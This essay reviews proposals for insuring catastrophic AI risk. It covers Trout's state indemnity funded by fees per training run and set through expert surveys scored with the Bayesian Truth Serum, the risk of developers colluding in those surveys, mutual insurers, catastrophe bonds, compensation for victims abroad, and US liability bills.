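*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a government indemnity for losses above what private insurers can cover. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would measure size by "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in the efficiency of training methods. Trout prefers indemnity to government reinsurance, in which the state would pay insurers instead of covering developers directly, because he wants developers to face the state's price for the risk.

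Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and private insurance covers the first $200 billion. The state would have to pay the other $800 billion, so a fair fee is

$800 billion ÷ 10,000 = $80 million

Because the developer pays before training starts, the fee also covers accidents during testing, which products liability misses.

A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate in a survey how likely each one is. The agency would repeat the survey at regular intervals, perhaps yearly, and set a scale of fees that would apply until the next one. A developer that had not taken part in the latest survey could not train a large model.

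Trout criticises the early Price-Anderson fees for ignoring safety, but his own scheme could have the same fault. He recommends that the fee depend on effective compute, and in his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size. A developer that tests its models in a properly sealed environment would then pay as much as one that doesn't. He mentions individual fees, but doesn't explain how the experts would judge each developer's precautions. The survey could cover particular precautions, and developers that took them could pay less. Inspectors would then have to check those precautions, though part of the survey's appeal was that it would reduce the need for inspections.

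### Paying experts to be honest

The usual way to reward a good forecaster is to wait and see whether she was right. That won't work for a disaster that will probably never happen. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method published by the psychologist Drazen Prelec in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

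score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. Experts also earn points for accurately predicting the others' answers, which gives them a reason to take the predictions seriously.

Suppose experts are asked whether a planned training run is dangerous, by some agreed definition, and each has seen some private evidence. Sixty percent of them have seen something worrying if the run is dangerous, and 20 percent have if it is safe. Before seeing the evidence, everyone thought the two possibilities equally likely.

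An expert who has seen something worrying now puts the chance of danger at three in four and expects half the group to answer yes. An expert who has seen nothing worrying puts it at one in three and expects a third of the group to answer yes. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

| | If the run is dangerous | If the run is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 60% | 20% |
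| Average predicted share answering yes | 43% | 36% |
| Score for answering yes | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for answering no | −0.34 | 0.24 |

The worried expert expects to score 0.11 on average by answering yes and −0.19 by answering no. The other expert expects 0.05 for no and −0.28 for yes, so both expect to score higher by telling the truth. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, and therefore expect the group to underestimate how common that opinion is.

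The result holds only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest. It also assumes that experts have no other reason to lie, but developers obviously do.

### Developers that answer together

Suppose 100 people answer the survey, including five from developers, and the average of all 100 estimates gives a fee of $80 million per training run. If all five developers reported no risk at all, the average would fall by 5 percent, and each developer would save $4 million per run. The reward for honesty would have to be larger than that saving, and Trout suggests increasing it dramatically.

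Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Lying would then not directly save the developer money. Developers could still agree to lie for one another, which would save each about $3.2 million, but each would be tempted to break the agreement to raise its competitors' fees. Trout compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. But the same temptation could make developers exaggerate the risk, because a high answer would raise their rivals' fees and not their own.

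Collusion is also easier to sustain when the same few companies meet every year, because the others can punish a company that broke the agreement last time. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. Finding enough independent respondents could be difficult, for the same reason that people suing a developer struggle to find independent experts.

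He would also forbid participants to run their own surveys of experts shortly before the official one. An expert who knows how the others will answer can aim for a high score without thinking about the risk. But researchers already publish large surveys of what AI experts believe, and participants could still use those.

### Experts who are wrong together

Honest experts can still be wrong, and if they have all read the same papers and share the same mistaken assumption, the scoring method cannot detect the error. Suppose the true risk in our example is 1 in 1,000, but the experts honestly put it at 1 in 10,000. The fee would be $80 million instead of the $800 million it should be. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the training run causes no disaster, so nobody discovers that the fee was too low.

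In the collider review, physicists who had nothing to gain from misleading anybody still made an elementary mistake about 500 million years of safe running. A survey of other physicists would have helped only if some of them had spotted the mistake and had expected more of the group to share their view than the others expected.

The survey still has some use. A court or an agency would have to rely on many of the same experts, and a jury would hear from only a few of them. The survey collects opinions from people who don't have to persuade anyone, and it lets developers reveal how worried they are without disclosing how their models work. But the fee's accuracy is limited by the experts' understanding, and Trout acknowledges that the scoring method needs more testing.

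Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests getting estimates from insurers instead. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes that it do the same for severe AI risks. Insurers have more practice than AI researchers at turning a scenario into a price. But they have no money at stake in a hypothetical exercise, and on AI they would probably have to consult the same experts.

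### Losses that no state can pay

An indemnity is useful only if the state can honor it. The American government could borrow $800 billion after a disaster. But a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 would cost $16 trillion, more than half of annual national output, and a government that had promised to cover it would have to pay while its tax revenue was collapsing.

The government's promise to pay would be worth nothing if an accident killed everyone. Trout says in a footnote that governments are as judgment-proof as companies when the risk is to human existence. The scheme can still discourage such risks, because the developer pays the fee in advance. For these risks, the fee works as a tax on creating them rather than as insurance, and Trout notes that the whole programme can be seen the same way.

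As a tax, it depends on extremely small probabilities. At $9 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $72 quadrillion.

| Chance that a training run causes extinction | Fee for that risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $72 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $72 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | $72,000 |

The highest of these fees would stop the training run, and the lowest would make no difference. Surveys can't be used to distinguish a 1 in a million chance from a 1 in a billion chance, so officials would in practice have to choose how much weight to give extinction. They might do better to forbid the most dangerous training runs until someone shows they are safe, and to use the fee for risks that experts can estimate at least roughly.

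### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout recommends spending the revenue on public purposes, including research that would make AI safer and so reduce later fees. All developers benefit from such research, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay for it. To counter this, he would match their contributions through Quadratic Financing, which sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the individual contributions and squaring the sum.

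If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, and officials don't have to judge the science.

A company can cheat by pretending to be several. If the developer with $4 million sends the money through four front organisations, it collects the same $12 million. Trout calls for basic defences against such fraud. Developers may also prefer research that makes their products both safer and more useful, such as stopping a model from making things up, over research that might show that a product is too dangerous to sell.

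Money spent on research is also no longer available for victims, but if the state instead saved one $80 million fee every year, it would need 10,000 years to collect $800 billion. Victims would have to rely on the Treasury either way, so the fee is more useful as a reason to be careful than as a reserve.

### Fees or punitive damages

Trout offers his scheme as an alternative to Weil's proposal to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe through punitive damages in smaller cases. He makes four objections to that proposal. Such awards would be new and might violate the Constitution, and the change would affect all of tort law, not just AI. Courts might struggle to find smaller accidents related to the catastrophes. Their estimates of the risk would vary from case to case and ignore much of what experts know. Finally, a developer could learn little about what to fix from an award that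 reflects so many uncertain judgements, and might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety research.

The last objection is persuasive. A developer could learn from an annual survey that experts worry most about, say, stolen models, and improve its security before the next one. But this requires a fee that falls when the developer's security improves, and a fee based only on effective compute would not fall. The objection about estimates applies to both schemes, although a hundred experts will probably estimate better than one jury.

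Trout's list leaves out Weil's point that a jury judges a model after it has failed, whereas survey respondents have to judge every developer in advance, including those that have hidden their failures. The two approaches could work together, with the fee covering the general risk and courts dealing with developers that misled the respondents.

### Layers of cover and an insurer owned by developers

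Trout and colleagues return to catastrophic losses at the end of their July 2026 paper. Its contributors include Weil and people from insurance companies, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't all endorse everything in it. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The paper's estimate that a lack of insurance could cost the American economy $200 billion over a decade comes from that company, which has a commercial interest in people believing it.

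The paper proposes layered cover in which private money pays first and the government pays for the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. The paper argues that an AI disaster might likewise cause insurers to stop covering AI everywhere, even for businesses unconnected to the disaster. This is a sensible reason for the state to promise cover in advance, although it concerns the survival of businesses more than compensation for the injured. The paper also cites evidence that the terrorism backstop created after the attacks, which it describes as a straight subsidy, has made policyholders less careful.

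Trout and colleagues take the Price-Anderson Act as their precedent and say the government pays for its top layer of coverage, but a copy of that law for AI would only commit Congress to consider paying. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) makes a similar proposal but includes federal reinsurance above the required private insurance and a shared industry pool, which would commit the government to paying for the top layer.

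The industry layer could be a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, which also encouraged people to build in brick. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual owned by the leading AI developers. It would enforce standards, fund safety research and have members review one another's accidents. Dattani thinks this would teach the industry more than lawsuits do, because most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers rather than an expert investigation.

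The nuclear industry provides some support for the idea. Members of its mutual insurer must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recounts how, after a power company ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

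An AI mutual would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool to share a loss. If five developers together promised the pool's $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times the charge per reactor. They could probably afford that, but a $100 billion accident would cost them $20 billion each, just as the accident made investors nervous about all of them. AI developers also compete much more fiercely than power companies do, so a developer might not want a rival's engineers examining its unreleased models, and the members might agree on standards that mainly kept newcomers out. The nuclear institute had a strong regulator behind it, and a mutual without one might be more lenient with its owners.

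A proposal published in Lawfare would give AI developers a reason to watch one another without forming a mutual insurer. After a catastrophe, the company responsible would pay as much as it could, and the other developers would be jointly liable for the rest. The proposal is modeled on the associations through which American insurers cover the policies of a failed insurer. Developers would need some right to inspect a reckless rival or complain about it. A careful developer would also have to pay for an accident it had no power to prevent.

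Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if disaster strikes, could provide another layer of cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that they could cover losses that ordinary insurance can't and push developers towards tougher safety standards, because a developer that investors distrusted would have to offer them more interest. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful, because investors know much less than the developers and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling a bond. Investors must also put up the full amount in advance, which means $100 billion for $100 billion of cover. Catastrophe bonds supply only about half a percent of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

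The state tests some AI models for their ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and keeps the results secret. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could give insurers summary scores from these tests, which no private tester could produce. It could also require security measures or more openness from developers in return for its promise to pay.

### Victims in other countries

A backstop funded by American taxpayers might do little for victims elsewhere. Tran (2026) describes, in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's freely available model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but it is unclear what the American developer owes them. The patients may also live in a country with slow courts and few insurers.

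Tran looks for models in other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international scheme compensated people injured by vaccines in poorer countries without requiring them to prove fault, even where there were hardly any working courts. For nuclear accidents, private insurance comes first, followed by national funds and then cooperation between states. A similar arrangement for AI would require rich countries to pay for harm abroad while competing to build the technology, and Tran doesn't predict that they will.

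The paper's main objection to state backing also applies domestically. Vaccines and financial stability benefit almost everybody, whereas private companies develop AI largely for profit. A public guarantee could make taxpayers cover the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Tran finds the case for state backing stronger where the government is involved, for example by deploying a system or developing it with a company. Brennan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about rocket launches.

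Charging the companies a fair fee for the guarantee would address part of this objection. But if experts underestimated the risk, the fee would be too low and taxpayers would make up the difference.

### Immunity, caps and indemnity in American bills

Limits on a developer's liability vary greatly in how they affect victims, though politicians and companies often call any such limit a "shield". Suppose an AI accident does $1 trillion of damage and the victims can prove their case. The developer could pay $300 billion itself and has another $20 billion of insurance.

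| Rule | Developer and its insurer pay | Others pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $320 billion | Nothing | $680 billion |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing | $1 trillion |
| Cap at $200 billion | $200 billion | Nothing | $800 billion |
| Cap at $200 billion, with state indemnity above it | $200 billion | Treasury: $800 billion | Nothing |
| Joint liability with four equally rich rivals | $320 billion | Rivals: $680 billion | Nothing |

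The first and last rows are optimistic because much of an AI developer's wealth is the value investors place on its future profits, and a disaster could wipe that out.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would give the developer of a large model immunity from liability for "critical harms", such as an attack with a biological weapon that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and would lose the immunity if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Negligence would not remove the immunity, so a negligent developer could owe damages for an attack that seriously injured 50 people but nothing for one that seriously injured 500. The bill would not provide public money for the victims. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported it.

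The RISE Act, a federal bill that Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, offered a narrower immunity. It covered mistakes by AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, if the developer published certain information about the tool. An injured patient could still sue her doctor. In the same year, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act to make lawsuits easier by letting people sue AI developers in federal court over a defective design or a failure to warn.

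None of these three bills would create a state indemnity. A legislature that wanted to get developers to publish their safety plans, as the Illinois bill is meant to, could cap liability for those that do and use public money to cover losses above the cap, so that injured people would still have a source of compensation.
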